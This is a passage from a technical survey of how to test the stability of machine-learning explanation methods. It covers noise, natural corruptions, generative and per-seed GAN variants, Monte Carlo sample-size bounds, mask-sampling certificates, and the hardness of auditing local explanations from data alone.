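A tester looking for explanations that change while the prediction stays the same has to discard the misclassified copies. She can do this before explaining them, with one model evaluation per copy. To keep 100 copies, she would have to generate about 200 at the first setting, 670 at the second and 4,000 at the third. The resulting failure rate applies only to noisy copies that keep their class.

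Noise can also create inputs that could not occur. For example, changing age and years of employment independently might produce a loan applicant who started work at age four. The model's response to such an unfamiliar input may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones. *XU-RS* (2026) repeats this concern about removing features.

#### Moving towards real examples

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses the "Swiss roll", a synthetic dataset whose points lie on a rolled-up sheet, to illustrate the problem. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was enough to push variants of these points off the sheet.

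Their alternative moves the seed towards real data. They divide the validation set into clusters of about ten examples and represent each cluster by its most central member, the medoid. To vary a seed $x$, they find its cluster, pick one of the (by default) five medoids nearest to that cluster's own, and move each numerical feature part of the way towards this medoid $x^M$:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \bar{\alpha})\,x + \bar{\alpha}\,x^M.$$

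The fraction $\bar{\alpha}$ is random and averages 5% by default. Categorical features, such as employment type, occasionally take the medoid's value. The method generates 100 variants per seed and discards any that change the prediction, with settings tuned so that at least 95% are kept on average.

Explanations were more stable on these variants than on noisy ones. Vascotto and colleagues had already listed this result among the properties that a good stability measure should show, so it is weak evidence for their measure. The new variants may also be closer to the seed than the noisy ones, since 5% of the distance to a neighbouring example can be very small.

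A more independent check measures how well low stability scores identify the inputs on which three differently sized networks disagree. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a ranking that combined three explainers, the medoid variants did better than noise on five of the seven datasets where the check was possible. On Adult, a census dataset, noise did better, with 0.83 against 0.70.

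*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), which uses the same kind of variant, argues that an evaluation is trustworthy only if the neighbourhood follows the observed data. This requirement seems right for estimating failures in ordinary use, but it is too strict for testing for tampering, because an attacker can submit implausible inputs. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) distinguishes between these two purposes and claims only that its variants help estimate failures in ordinary use.

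Testers can also use noise to see which features account for a large discrepancy. Gan (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, applies a statistical test to each feature's scores across noisy copies of an input and calculates a confidence interval for each score.

### Corruptions that occur in practice

Natural corruptions imitate the faults of real equipment and storage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied three of them to medical images: reduced contrast, JPEG compression, and speckle noise from sensor irregularities. Reducing contrast or compressing an image changes many pixels in a coordinated way, which noise added independently to each pixel would almost never do. But testers can reproduce only the faults that someone has thought to model, and a new scanner may introduce others.

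Repetto and colleagues corrupted every test image and averaged the similarity between the explanations before and after. On clean photographs of skin lesions, their eight networks were 91% to 93% accurate. Reducing the contrast hardly affected accuracy, but JPEG compression lowered it to between 72% and 83%, and speckle noise to between 72% and 79%. VGG16's accuracy fell from 91% to 73% under JPEG compression, so at least 18% of its predictions must have changed. An explanation may rightly change when the prediction does, so the averages for JPEG and speckle mix stability failures with changes that could be correct.

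The contrast results are easier to interpret because the accuracy of the network, ResNet50, only fell from 91% to 90%. The structural similarity between the explanations (1 means identical) averaged 0.95 for GradCAM++, a refinement of GradCAM, and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. Under JPEG compression, the averages were 0.78 for GradCAM++ and 0.61 for SmoothGrad. However, SmoothGrad was more stable than GradCAM++ under JPEG compression when measured by the Euclidean distance between heatmaps. A tester could remove some of the ambiguity by reporting results separately for images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction stayed the same.

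The severity of a corruption also needs checking. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, draws on photographs with 19 corruptions at five levels of severity, but leaves out the highest level because it often hides the object completely. For the image model CLIP, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from level 3 and shot noise (which imitates the randomness of light reaching a sensor) from level 4. A hospital could compare corrupted images with its own poor scans. To combine the separate failure rates into one, it would also need to know how often each fault occurs there.

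### Inputs built to a recipe

A program can build inputs from rules, which lets the tester produce rare cases on purpose. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) draws circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Some shapes are very small, which makes them hard for explainers that return coarse maps, such as GradCAM. A set of ordinary photographs might contain few objects that small.

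The recipe also gives an approximate answer to which pixels an explanation should highlight. Only the shape predicts the class, so the paper assumes that the trained network relies on the whole area the shape occupies. If the network needs only part of that area (one corner is enough to tell a triangle from a circle), the test will penalise a correct explanation. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their trained network.

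These images are not meant to be realistic, so the results may not carry over to real images. One check is whether a different criterion, applied to real images, ranks the explainers similarly. The trojan images of Casper and colleagues are a compromise, since they are real photographs with a trigger pasted over about 8% of the area. Both kinds of image require a specially trained network, as does the random-label test.

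### Generative models

A generative model learns from examples to turn a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a new input. A small change to the vector can alter the pose of an animal or the colour of a car, so a variant can differ from the seed in almost every pixel and still look natural. Noise and corruptions rarely produce such variants. However, the generator may never produce things that were rare or absent in its training data.

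Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compare three types of generative model. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images and reconstruct them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step. The researchers used each type to search for images that a classifier would get wrong, then asked 364 people whether the resulting images were valid and what they showed.

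| Generator and subject | Misclassified images found | Judged valid | Valid and still showing the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Diffusion, house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Diffusion, CIFAR10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Diffusion, pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Almost all of the diffusion model's pizza images were usable, but almost none of its house numbers were. The search had selected these images because they caused errors, so ordinary samples are probably more realistic. Before the search began, the classifier recognised 95 of the diffusion model's 100 house numbers. The autoencoder did much worse on larger photographs, where the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears.

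Inputs are harder to keep realistic when they are selected for causing failures. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella recall their earlier finding that artificial inputs that cause misbehaviour are more often invalid when the system under test is good. Something similar could happen with explainers. If a stable explainer fails only on distorted images, a search for its failures will return distorted images.

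Automatic checks are cheaper than human judges. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and uses nearest neighbours to check that the generated ones lie where real ones are common. Maryam and colleagues preferred human judges because such checks can miss a change in what the image shows. For example, a 9 that has become a convincing 4 would pass. If the classifier still labels it a 9, the explanation may have changed because the digit did, which does not necessarily mean the explainer failed. A person should therefore look at the variants on which the explanation appears to fail.

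Generating the variants can take longer than explaining them. On the graphics card that Maryam and colleagues used, generating a 224 × 224 pixel image took 12 milliseconds with the autoencoder, 21 with the GAN and 1.9 seconds with the diffusion model. At those speeds, 10,000 variants take two minutes, three and a half minutes and over five hours. Diffusion would take up most of the time in a test of input gradients but would hardly matter for an explainer that takes minutes per image. But the GAN for large photographs took 15 days to train, while adapting an existing diffusion model to teddy bears and pizzas took half an hour.

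All of that work tested classifiers. A tester could apply a stability criterion to the same images, but researchers have rarely used diffusion models to screen explainers.

Language models could do the same for text by rewriting an input without changing its meaning. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a related experiment on attributing a chatbot's unsafe behaviour to particular turns of a conversation and to passages within them. When every user turn was paraphrased, the $F_1$ score (out of 100) for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9. The score for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, and the rate of false attributions barely changed. The test kept the original answers, so it assumes that the paraphrases left the evidence where it was. If a paraphrase softened a harmful request, some of the drop could be justified.

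### A separate generator for each seed

Kiourti and colleagues object to using either noise or adversarial changes to generate similar inputs, because the model can respond differently to inputs that look alike or are numerically close. A large change in the explanation may then reflect a weakness of the model, and they want a test that isolates the explainer.

Their definition requires closeness in both input and output. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$, meaning its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The inputs similar to $x$ are

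$$S = \big\{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le r \big\}.$$

The explainer's score is the average distance between the explanation of the seed and those of similar inputs:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim D}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution over $S$, and a low value means a stable explainer. OSR stands for Output Similarity-based Robustness. As an average, it can hide rare failures. In the two-sensor example, the gradient flips on one input in 72 and its scores then move by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives an average of about 0.02. An explainer whose scores moved by 0.02 on every input would get the same result.

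To sample from $D$, Kiourti and colleagues train a new GAN for every seed. Its "real" images are about 1,500 copies of that seed, so the discriminator pushes the generator to reproduce it. Two extra terms in the generator's objective are meant to control the logit and preserve the predicted class. Training took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR10 image and 3 minutes for a 224 × 224 chest X-ray. At that rate, training for 100 seeds would take about 77 minutes for CIFAR10 images or 5 hours for X-rays before the first explainer call.

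The resulting images spanned a wider range of distances than noisy copies do, and their logits were not all close to the bound. Image quality declined as the difference in logits grew.

#### Whether the loss matches the definition

The printed formula for controlling the logit does something different from the definition. If $\Delta = F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})$ is the drop in the logit, the penalty is

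$$\mathcal{L}_y = \begin{cases} |\Delta - \delta| & \text{if } \Delta < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta \ge \delta. \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 5$, the value behind the images in the paper, the penalty works out as follows.

| Drop in the logit | Similar enough by the definition? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (a rise) | Yes | 7 |
| 0 | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 |
| 9 | No | 0 |

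The formula penalises inputs within the bound but not those outside it. The term may still be useful because it pushes the generator away from an exact copy of the image, which a discriminator that has seen only copies of that image would otherwise favour. Kiourti and colleagues describe the training as moving away from $x$, but the formula sets no upper limit on the drop. They rely on a high $\delta$ and on the third term, which is supposed to keep the predicted class.

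The text describes that term as comparing the outputs for the original and generated images, but the formula uses the generated image's output in both places. As printed, it would reward a confident prediction of any class. The code may well differ from the printed formula. Either way, a tester can evaluate the model on each generated image and discard those outside $S$. She should also check the input distance, because the method doesn't explicitly bound it.

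A deeper difficulty is that $S$ is a set of inputs, with no specification of how often each should occur. Kiourti and colleagues call $D$ the unknown true distribution, but they compute the average over whatever their generator produces. A second GAN trained on the same seed from a different random start might give a different average, so comparing the two would be a sensible check. A generator also cannot learn how X-rays vary between patients from 1,500 copies of one X-ray. The method explores the neighbourhood of a seed, so its coverage of the rest of the data distribution depends on which seeds are chosen.

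#### The test on good and bad models

They argue that a metric that isolates the explainer should rank explainers in the same order however well the model has learned its task. They trained two networks on each of three datasets and stopped training the second after one or two passes through the data. OSR gave the same ranking for both networks on all three datasets, but the older metrics did not, as these examples show.

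| Dataset | Accuracy of the two networks | Change in ranking under an older metric |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% and 69.0% | SmoothGrad rose from second to first |
| CIFAR10 | 83.9% and 56.9% | Integrated gradients rose from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% and 76.5% | Guided backpropagation fell from third to last |

At least the last two changes occurred with the sensitivity metric, which measures the largest difference between the seed's explanation and the explanations of nearby training examples in the same predicted class. Another older metric, based on the smallest change that causes a misclassification, was too slow to run on the X-rays.

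A stable ranking can still be wrong. An edge detector would do well on this test because its output depends only on the image. It might rank highly for both the good and the bad network while explaining neither. The paper's own results raise the same concern, since SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of removing features.

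It is also doubtful that the ranking should stay the same. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, Kernel SHAP was narrowly the least stable of five explainers on the hand-set network but the second most stable on networks trained on the same task. If stability depends on the combination of model and explainer, a metric that always ranks explainers in the same order may fail to capture that dependence. The units of the scores could also help keep the ranking fixed, since multiplying an explainer's scores by ten multiplies its OSR by ten for every model. But units cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity uses the same distance and its rankings did change.

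### Coverage of seeds and of variants

Coverage is how much of the deployment input distribution a search has examined. It depends on which seed inputs the tester draws and which variants she tries around each. Explaining $n$ seeds and $m$ variants of each takes $n(m + 1)$ explainer calls, so with a fixed budget, using more seeds means trying fewer variants of each.

The sensor model shows why extra variants cannot make up for missing seeds. Each reading can move by up to 0.03, so the gradient can flip only if the two readings start less than 0.06 apart. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 across the situations where the alarm is used. Then 94% of seeds can never produce a flip. The other 6% fail on an average of one variant in six, so the overall failure probability is 1%. A tester who picks ten seeds at random has a 54% chance of picking no vulnerable ones, in which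 case she would report no failures even after a million explainer calls.

Published tests differ in how many inputs they use and how many variants of each they generate. Repetto and colleagues used all 2,005 skin images in the test set but made only one variant of each image for each of the three corruptions. Vascotto and colleagues generated 100 variants for each of 1,000 people in the Adult dataset. Kiourti and colleagues can generate any number of variants with a trained GAN, but they do not state how many seeds their results cover.

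Real data also contain stable and unstable regions. When Vascotto and colleagues grouped similar inputs, those in the same group tended to have similar stability scores. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, three networks disagreed on 44% of the inputs with unstable explanations, compared with 18% of the others. Disagreement between models could therefore help a tester find seeds worth examining. A seed may score as stable by chance even if the region around it is unstable, so Vascotto and colleagues also predict each seed's stability from its neighbours and mark the seed as uncertain if the prediction is low.

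A tester can plot how far the variants lie from the seed and from one another, and how much the model's output changes. If the distances from the seed fall in a narrow band, as they do with uniform noise, she has examined only a thin shell of the ball around the seed. A wide band is better but can still miss whole directions, so it makes sense to combine several sources of variants and report the failure rate for each separately.

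Random draws of seeds can also leave out a rare class. Suppose a model predicts frost, which occurs on 2% of days. A hundred randomly chosen days will include about two with frost, too few to reveal much about the explanations for frosty days. The tester could choose 50 days of each kind instead, but she then has to weight the results by how common each kind is. If explanations fail on 20% of frosty days and 1% of the others, the failure rate in ordinary use is $0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 1\%$, or about 1.4%. Pooling the hundred days without weights would give 10.5%.

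## Screening by random sampling and the number of inputs it needs

After choosing a source of inputs, a tester must decide how many to draw. The number depends on how rare the failures are and what she wants to claim afterwards.

The simplest form of screening is plain Monte Carlo, which estimates the failure probability as the fraction of independent random draws that fail. The tester first fixes the input source, the failure criterion (including its cut-off) and the number of draws $N$. She then draws $N$ inputs, generates an explanation for each and counts the failures. If 3 of 200 explanations fail, she estimates the failure probability at 1.5%.

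She should also report an interval, because another 200 draws would probably give a different count. The exact binomial interval contains every failure probability reasonably compatible with the count. For 3 failures in 200 draws, it runs from 0.3% to 4.3% at 95% confidence. That confidence level holds only if she keeps to her plan. It will be lower if she loosens the cut-off after seeing the results or stops drawing as soon as the count looks low.

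### How many draws each claim requires

Suppose the tester wants to estimate the failure probability $p$ to within $\varepsilon$, and write $\hat{p}$ for the share of failures she observes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

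If she wants this chance to be at most $\delta$, she can set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $N$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An estimate within 10 percentage points at 90% confidence ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$) therefore takes 150 draws, and one within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445.

She needs far fewer draws to show that failures are rare, provided she sees none. If the failure probability were above $\varepsilon$, the chance of $N$ draws without a failure would be less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most $\delta$ when

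$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

A tester who draws $N$ random inputs and finds no failure can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, provided $N$ is large enough. At 95% confidence, $N$ must be roughly $3/\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Draws to estimate the failure probability within $\pm\varepsilon$ | Draws without a failure to show that it is at most $\varepsilon$ |
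|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | 29 |
| 1% | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

*Both columns are for 95% confidence.*

If one of the tester's 299 explanations fails, the upper bound she can claim on the failure rate, at the same confidence, rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The two-sensor alarm shows what a small sample can miss. With a radius of 0.03, the gradient's explanation flips on one input in 72. The chance that 200 random draws all avoid the failing corner is

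$$\left(\tfrac{71}{72}\right)^{200} \approx 6\%.$$

With a radius of 0.026, the explanation flips on only 0.07% of inputs, so 200 random draws have an 86% chance of missing the corner where it flips. The tester would need 4,049 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, although the flip is as large as before.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of $p$, so it often requires more draws than necessary when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1.4%, the normal approximation gives about 530 draws for an error of one percentage point, compared with 18,445 from Hoeffding. The tester doesn't know the rate in advance, but she could run a small pilot to choose $N$, then draw a fresh sample and report the exact binomial interval.

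LIME once took ten minutes per explanation on a large image network. At that speed, 299 explainer calls take about two days and 18,445 take 128 days. If failures occur on one input in a million, screening takes a long time even with a fast explainer, since it takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Subset simulation, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, was designed for such cases.

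Some questions about explanations can be answered with a few random draws. Gan tests whether a feature's median score across noisy copies of an input is above a threshold. If the median were below the threshold, each copy would have at most an even chance of scoring above it, so the chance that five copies all did would be at most 1 in 32. Five explanations can therefore be enough for a test at the 5% level, though Gan uses ten by default because five leave too few features with a clear result. A small sample is informative about the median because half of all scores lie on each side of it, but ten explanations would reveal very little about a failure that affects 1% of inputs.

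#### When the draws are not independent

Both formulas assume that the draws are independent. A tester who makes 100 variants of each of ten seeds has 1,000 inputs, but variants of the same seed tend to pass or fail together.

When the gap between the alarm's two readings varied at random, the overall failure probability was 1%, but ten seeds had a 54% chance of including none that could flip. In that case, all 1,000 variants would pass, and if the tester put $N = 1{,}000$ into the formula, she would wrongly claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%.

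She can make the formula valid again by drawing a new seed for every variant, which requires 598 explainer calls for 299 seeds. She can also keep several variants per seed and average the failures for each seed, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent values between 0 and 1. But $N$ is then the number of seeds, however many variants she makes.

If she discards draws that change the prediction, only those she keeps count towards $N$.

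### Certifying one explanation by sampling masks

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formulas to certify individual explanations. It turns the scores into a selection by keeping the top 25% of features and hiding the rest. If the selection explains the prediction, revealing a few more features should not change the prediction. In one example, an image network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicts a coral reef when three more patches are visible.

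To define this precisely, let $\alpha$ be a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected features, and write $x \odot \alpha$ for the input with all other features hidden. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of masks that reveal up to $r$ additional features. The stability rate is the share of these masks that keep the prediction:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class}\big],$$

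where every mask in the set is equally likely.

Jin and colleagues' Stability Certification Algorithm draws $N$ masks at random, runs the model on each masked input, and reports the share of masks that leave the prediction unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 masks are enough to estimate this share, the stability rate, to within 0.1 at 90% confidence. If no mask changes the prediction, then by the formula for draws without a failure, 22 masks would be enough to show at the same confidence that at most 10% of masks change it. Jin and colleagues use 150 in both cases.

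Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches, of which an explanation selects 49 and hides 147. An exhaustive check would need a model evaluation for each of the 529,544 ways to reveal up to three hidden patches, while the sampling algorithm needs 150 evaluations and one explainer call. About 98% of those masks reveal exactly three patches, because there are far more ways to choose three than one or two. The rate for $r = 3$ therefore gives little information about smaller additions. Jin and colleagues mention that one could instead measure a separate rate for each exact number of added features and report the lowest.

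#### What the certificate covers

Jin and colleagues also use the algorithm to certify "hard stability", which means that no mask in the set changes the prediction. Random sampling cannot establish this unless it covers the whole set. If 150 sampled masks leave the prediction unchanged, one can conclude with 90% confidence only that at most 1.5% of the masks in the set change it. For masks that add up to three patches, that could still be about 8,000 masks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

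An earlier method, MuS, gives a guarantee for every mask. It replaces the model with a smoothed version that averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the input. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model and only to small additions. If smoothing keeps each feature with probability ¼, the method can certify at most two extra features, and the model loses accuracy at that level. A user who wants to keep the original model therefore has to accept a statistical guarantee.

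Jin and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, the newer method MFABA and random selection on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts. On the image networks, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four methods did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were harder to distinguish. The results depend on how the tester hides features and how many she selects, and Jin and colleagues used only square patches and the top 25% of features. A mostly hidden image also differs greatly from the training data, which was a problem for removal tests too.

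Each certificate concerns one explanation of one input. The 150 draws are masks of the same photograph, so they provide no evidence about the explanation of another photograph. Each certificate also has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so up to 200 of 2,000 could be wrong on average. Making all 2,000 hold simultaneously with 90% confidence would take 530 masks per image, only about 3.5 times as many, because $N$ depends on the logarithm of $\delta$.

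To draw a conclusion about a population of images, a tester has to treat each image as one draw. With 2,000 independently chosen images, she could estimate the share that meets a criterion to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Using more masks per image would make each image's result more reliable but would not reduce that margin.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) applies the same kind of calculation to single explanations. It fixes the features that an explanation selects, draws the others at random, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It derives the number of samples from the tolerance and the confidence level.

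### The largest discrepancy in a sample

Many tests of stability report the largest change in the explanation instead of a failure rate. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert.$$

This is the worst-case discrepancy with distance as the measure, except that the prediction may change. Yeh and colleagues say it can be "robustly estimated via Monte-Carlo sampling", which means drawing inputs from the ball, explaining them, and taking the largest change in the explanation.

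For a deterministic explainer, that procedure never overestimates the maximum, because every sampled input lies in the ball. The estimate equals the maximum only if one of the draws is a worst case, and adding draws can raise the estimate but not lower it.

The error can be large when the sample is small. *NoiseGrad* (2021) uses ten draws per input. In the sensor example with a radius of 0.03, ten draws all miss the failing corner 87% of the time. The tester would then report a max-sensitivity of 0, although the true value is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. She might get 0 again each time she repeated the test, so consistent results don't show that the estimate is close to the maximum.

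A sampled maximum does support a weaker claim about how many inputs exceed it. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs had discrepancies above the sampled maximum, all $N$ draws would have missed them with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So after 299 draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs exceed the largest discrepancy she saw. After ten draws, she can say only that at most 26% do. These percentages refer to the distribution she drew from. A sampled maximum is best reported in this form, with the number of draws.

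#### Dividing by the distance moved

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B(x, r)} \frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}.$$

The ratio gives more weight to changes close to the seed. At the seed (1.00, 0.95), the nearest flip is about 0.035 away, so the ratio approaches 40. If the readings differed by only 0.001, the ratio would approach 2,000, although the flip would be no larger. Max-sensitivity would be $\sqrt{2}$ in both cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider no single value ideal and use the ratio only to compare explainers.

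They estimated the maximum in two ways. For continuous inputs they used Bayesian optimisation, which, unlike random sampling, chooses each new input based on the results so far. It still gives only a lower bound, because it tests a limited number of inputs. They allowed 200 evaluations for most explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the search took so long that they ran it on only a few. One perturbed photograph looked almost the same as the original, and the predicted class's probability fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient's heatmap changed considerably.

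Their other method suits categorical data, where tiny changes make little sense. They take the maximum over pairs of real examples that lie close together. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they used the roughly 600 test examples, which requires about 600 explainer calls. Comparing the pairs afterward takes hardly any computation. The result is exact for those examples but again only a lower bound for the population, since a larger test set could contain a worse pair.

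An explainer looks more stable when the search for its failures uses fewer evaluations, which complicates comparisons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which perturb the input and observe the model's output, are less stable than gradient-based ones. They searched less thoroughly for failures of LIME and SHAP, which could have hidden part of the difference but not created it.

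If LIME draws new random samples for each explanation, the difference in scores does not shrink with the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so the ratio of difference to distance becomes very large when the two inputs are close. This random variation can push the measured maximum above the largest ratio that LIME's average scores would give. A tester can check for this by fixing the random samples that LIME uses.

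An upper bound on the ratio requires a proof, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives one for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and does not depend on the number of features. To use it, the tester needs to know the largest gradient. If she estimates it from a sample, she may underestimate it, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

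### Auditing explanations from data alone

So far, the tester could explain every sampled input and apply the criterion. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who cannot do this. In its example, a company uses a model to screen job applications and gives each applicant a decision with an explanation. The company might want its explanations to make the process look fair. A regulator or a group of applicants can collect and compare decisions and explanations, but cannot see the model or submit invented applications.

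They treat the explanation of an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $h_x$ that is supposed to imitate the model inside the region. Anchors, for example, returns a box of inputs in which the decision should nearly always be the same. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the explanation gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[h_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big],$$

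where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. An explanation is unacceptable if its local loss reaches a threshold $\gamma$, and the explainability loss is the share of unacceptable explanations:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[L(x) \ge \gamma\big].$$

This is a failure probability with a criterion based on faithfulness. The auditor cannot tell from one applicant's decision and explanation whether the explanation is acceptable, so she has to find other applicants in the same region and check their decisions. How long this takes depends on the locality $\lambda$, the probability that a random data point falls in the smallest region the explainer uses.

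#### Why one applicant per region is not enough

An auditor who checks only one applicant per region cannot make up for it by checking many regions. Suppose that at company A, half of the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20% of the applicants in their regions, while at company B, every explanation is wrong for 10%. If an explanation is unacceptable when it is wrong for more than 15% of applicants, half of A's explanations are unacceptable and none of B's are. The auditor would find about 10% of decisions inconsistent with the explanation at both companies, so she could not tell them apart.

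Checking two applicants in the same region would help, because both would contradict the explanation 2% of the time at A and 1% of the time at B. However, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct pairs of cases that still look identical when the auditor has several applicants per region. She needs more applicants in one region to get a more accurate estimate. When each region has probability $\lambda$, finding $k$ applicants in the same region requires a dataset whose size grows roughly as $1/\lambda^{1-1/k}$, which approaches $1/\lambda$ as $k$ increases.

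Their lower bound makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold (as a fraction of $\gamma$) and one for the estimated share of unacceptable explanations. For any auditing method and almost any continuous data distribution, there is a model and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of data points is at most

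$$n = \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

The proof supports $c_0 = 1/2592$ and $c_1 = 8$. With these constants and both tolerances at 0.01, 12,700 data points are too few when the locality is one in a million, and 7.3 million too few when it is one in a billion. These figures apply to models and explainers built to be hard to audit, and others with equally small regions may be easier.

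#### How an auditor can succeed

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that works when the regions are large enough. The auditor divides her data into two parts. For each explanation in one part, she finds the data points from the other part that fall inside its region and measures how often the explanation is wrong about them. She then reports the share of explanations whose measured loss exceeds the threshold. The number of data points she needs grows as $1/\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors.

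Suppose a user sets the threshold at 20% and accepts an error of 10 percentage points in both the local losses and the final share, with 90% confidence. The method then uses a region only if it contains at least 489 data points. If every region contains at least 1% of the data, the user needs about 776,000 data points in total. If the smallest region contains one millionth of the data, the user needs about 7.5 billion.

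As the regions shrink, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their values are far apart. With the tolerances of 0.01 from the earlier calculation, a threshold of 10% and a locality of one in a million, the method requires about $2 \times 10^{14}$ data points at 95% confidence. This is about ten orders of magnitude above the lower bound, so the theory gives little guidance on how large a practical audit should be.

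#### How small the regions are

Whether an audit is feasible depends on how local real explainers are, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a theoretical example. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. A linear explanation that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than one billionth with 20 features. This is because the spheres curve too much within a large ball for a linear classifier to separate them, and a ball small enough to avoid this problem contains hardly any data.

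The example is rather artificial, because with 20 features the outer sphere is less than a millionth of a radius from the middle one, and few real classes are so tightly interleaved. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are also extremely local, because a heatmap for one photograph is unlikely to describe the model's behaviour on another. This is plausible, but they do not measure the locality of any explainer on real data. They accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations when the data have few features, as in a small table.

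#### A tester who can generate inputs

The factor of $1/\lambda$ comes from waiting for data points to land in a region by chance. A tester with access to the model can instead generate inputs inside the region and run the model on them. With the looser tolerances above, checking 185 explanations with 489 generated inputs each would take 185 explainer calls and about 90,000 model evaluations, however small the regions were.

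But the local loss is defined over real cases in the region, so the inputs an auditor generates must follow the distribution of those cases. If she draws them uniformly from a ball instead, she measures how well the explanation matches the model on inputs that may never occur. She therefore still needs a realistic source of inputs, which is hardest to find when the region contains almost no real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to models, but leave open what kind.

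The tester also has to know the region where the explanation is meant to apply. Anchors provides this region, but a gradient does not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret a gradient as a linear classifier in a small ball around the input, so the tester still has to choose the radius. A smaller radius usually makes the explanation more accurate and less informative.

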